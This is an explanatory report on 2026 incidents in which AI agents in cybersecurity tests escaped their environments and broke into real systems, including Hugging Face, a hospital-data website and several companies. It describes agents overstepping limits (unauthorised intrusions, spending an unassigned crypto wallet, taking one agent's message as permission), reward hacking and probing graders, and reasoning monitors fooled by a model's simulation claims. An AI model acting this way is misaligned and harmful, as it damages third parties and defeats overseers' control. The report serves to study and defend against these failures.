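That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test. OpenAI staff presented the incident at Black Hat in August, and OpenAI published a technical report on August 26.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI had trained the internal model, which did most of the damage, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

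OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran the agents without several safeguards that its products have: the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work, the standing instructions, and the second model that reviews risky actions. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had also made the models less likely to refuse dangerous cyber work.

The agents escaped a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

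OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shuts it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
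| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services. One agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, but Modal's own systems were not breached.

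OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The attack was persistent but not very efficient. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, noted that the agents only simulated the potentially destructive commands they sent to the company's cloud systems, and concluded that they weren't trying to break anything.

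OpenAI first explained the agents' attack on another company as an attempt to get the answers to the test. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. That information could not have improved their scores. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

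METR's account of the motive is less certain than its count of agents. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text mentions any important removals.

### Familiar weaknesses without an attacker

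Much of this was familiar from the conference talks. The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI had given many of its test jobs the same credential for an internal service. That service had flaws, and taking it over gave the agents far more access than their tests required. Cline had made a similar mistake with its issue agent.

The differences were that no outsider had planted any instructions and that the agents themselves found new flaws, in both OpenAI's internal software and Hugging Face's systems. Black Hat's 2026 programme included talks about people using AI systems to find new flaws in chosen targets, but few talks considered what an agent with this ability might do when it gets stuck on a task.

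This makes a list of published flaws less useful for protecting against a capable agent. A company that has fixed everything on the list is safe from an agent that can only use known methods, but one that can find new flaws may still get through. OpenAI draws a similar lesson in its report and recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to defeat it.

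OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission, although the message had no more authority than a stranger's email. This is the same mistake agents make in prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent working on a similar test.

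Conference research anticipated this. Meged had shown one Codex agent leaving instructions for a more powerful one, and Tenet had used Sentry's agent to pass bad advice to a coding agent. But some of OpenAI's agents read the same messages, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part.

The usual defences differ in how well they carry over from hijacked agents to self-directed ones:

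| Defence | Against a hijacked agent | Against a self-directed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering hostile text | Stops some attacks | Helps only if other agents' messages are the problem |
| Removing credentials the task doesn't need | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, unless the agent finds other credentials |
| Restricting network access | Makes theft harder | Makes outside harm harder, unless the agent finds a flaw in the restriction |
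| Reviewing actions before they run | Can stop harmful actions | Can stop harmful actions, if the reviewer recognises them |
| Training the model to stop when a task is impossible | Little help | Removes one common cause |

The conference advice on least privilege, network limits and independent review still applies, because these measures help in both cases. Better filters for suspicious text would have done little to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

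### OpenAI's other cases

OpenAI's later disclosures make it less likely that the Hugging Face incident was a freak result of telling persistent models to hack things. By mid-October, the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

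Some of these agents had ordinary tasks. One was doing research when a government website refused its request. It got around the site's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. OpenAI's automated grader did not consistently flag this, and marked some of the agent's answers correct. OpenAI rated the case critical but did not name the website.

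In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have taken them. OpenAI discovered this in September, more than two months later. Both agents found something they could technically use and treated that as a reason to use it. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes six earlier disclosures, including cases of hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online.

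The 19 cases are a minimum, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. The company knew about this for weeks but did not disclose it, on the grounds that it resembled incidents it had already shared. That is a poor reason, because outsiders need to know about repeated incidents to judge how common the problem is. Even with a complete list, they could not calculate a failure rate without knowing the total number of runs.

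The cases are also limited evidence about products people can buy, because OpenAI found most of them in its own training and testing, often with unreleased models. But the hospital data case shows that an agent can break into something without being given a hacking task.

### Incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A few hundred tests would probably miss a failure this rare, but companies run agents many thousands of times.

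All three incidents began with an operational mistake. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left it connected. The models then responded differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but continued.
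- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on a public software registry, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

The models mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. They did serious damage without having to discover new weaknesses, so these incidents support the inference from conference findings better than the Hugging Face incident does.

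In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by July, and neither had noticed anything. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

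Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. The UK AI Security Institute described another case in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which Anthropic had not done in its tests. Three developers and a government tester have reported similar incidents, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's test environment.

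### Poor supervision or a problem with the model

One explanation is that people failed to supervise the agents. A WeLiveSecurity writer covering OpenAI's Black Hat talk calls the incident "a human failing". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also stresses the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI let the test continue after the June alert. It already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

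OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task can drop more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. This result comes from the company's own tests after the event. If a 100-fold drop had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined.

If supervision was the main problem, conference findings are a good guide to more autonomous agents. Companies would need to limit permissions, protect credentials, isolate their tests and respond to alerts, much as security speakers have long recommended.

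The other explanation is that training had given the models the wrong aims. They pursued a passing score even when that meant breaking into someone else's systems. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original exploited a flaw to copy it, and received a high reward. This is called reward hacking, and it makes similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI also found that agents' unauthorised probing of their surroundings became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, also suspects that automated graders had rewarded successful cheating.

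Anthropic's change of mind is strong evidence for this second view. In July, the company called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intended. It based that judgment on what the models wrote about their situation. Mythos 5, for example, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic later edited the evidence in the original transcript and reran Mythos 5 from points within it. With clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, as well as to poor security. It also warns that the internal model may have stopped by luck, because that model usually continued the attack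 in reruns.

If the models' aims were the main problem, conference findings would be less useful. Two agents could have the same permissions and software, yet only one might break into another company when it got stuck, and a list of software flaws couldn't show which one. Better supervision would also be less dependable. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

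Neither explanation is enough by itself. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended, which is an ordinary security measure. OpenAI had tried to seal off its environment, but its agents broke out. The aims the models had learned help explain why they tried, and weak supervision helps explain why they got so far. Conference findings are therefore more useful for predicting what damage an agent could do than whether it will try to do any.

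Researchers would need different experiments to test for the second part. Public competitions measure whether an agent obeys an attacker, but they rarely give it an impossible task. Anthropic admits that its own tests had the same gap. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution, but it has since added one.

### Better resistance and wider reach

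The expected harm from prompt injection depends on how many attacks an agent encounters, how often they succeed, and how much damage each success does. Newer models from some developers are much harder to hijack, which should make autonomous agents safer if the other two factors stay the same. Suppose an agent encounters 100 attacks, each with a 5% chance of success, so that five succeed on average. If a newer model cuts the success rate to 0.5% but works for longer and encounters 1,000 attacks, the average is still five. If each success also exposes three times as much data, the expected harm triples despite the lower success rate.

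These numbers are invented, and better resistance could easily outpace the growth in exposure. A company can also limit exposure by giving an agent fewer sources to read and fewer systems to reach. But if it gives the agent more access because the model has improved, it loses some or all of the added safety.

Resistance to hijacking also doesn't guarantee that a model will show restraint in carrying out its owner's instructions. In the benchmark results Anthropic published in July, Mythos 5 was the second most resistant model to prompt injection. But when Anthropic recreated its own incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was the most prone of the models tested to attack systems outside its task, and it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

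Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better, taking such actions about 30% of the time. Each time, they first wrote, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real system. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are running. That is probably true of any single task, but a company that runs an agent on a million tasks needs to plan for failures that a few thousand tests would miss.
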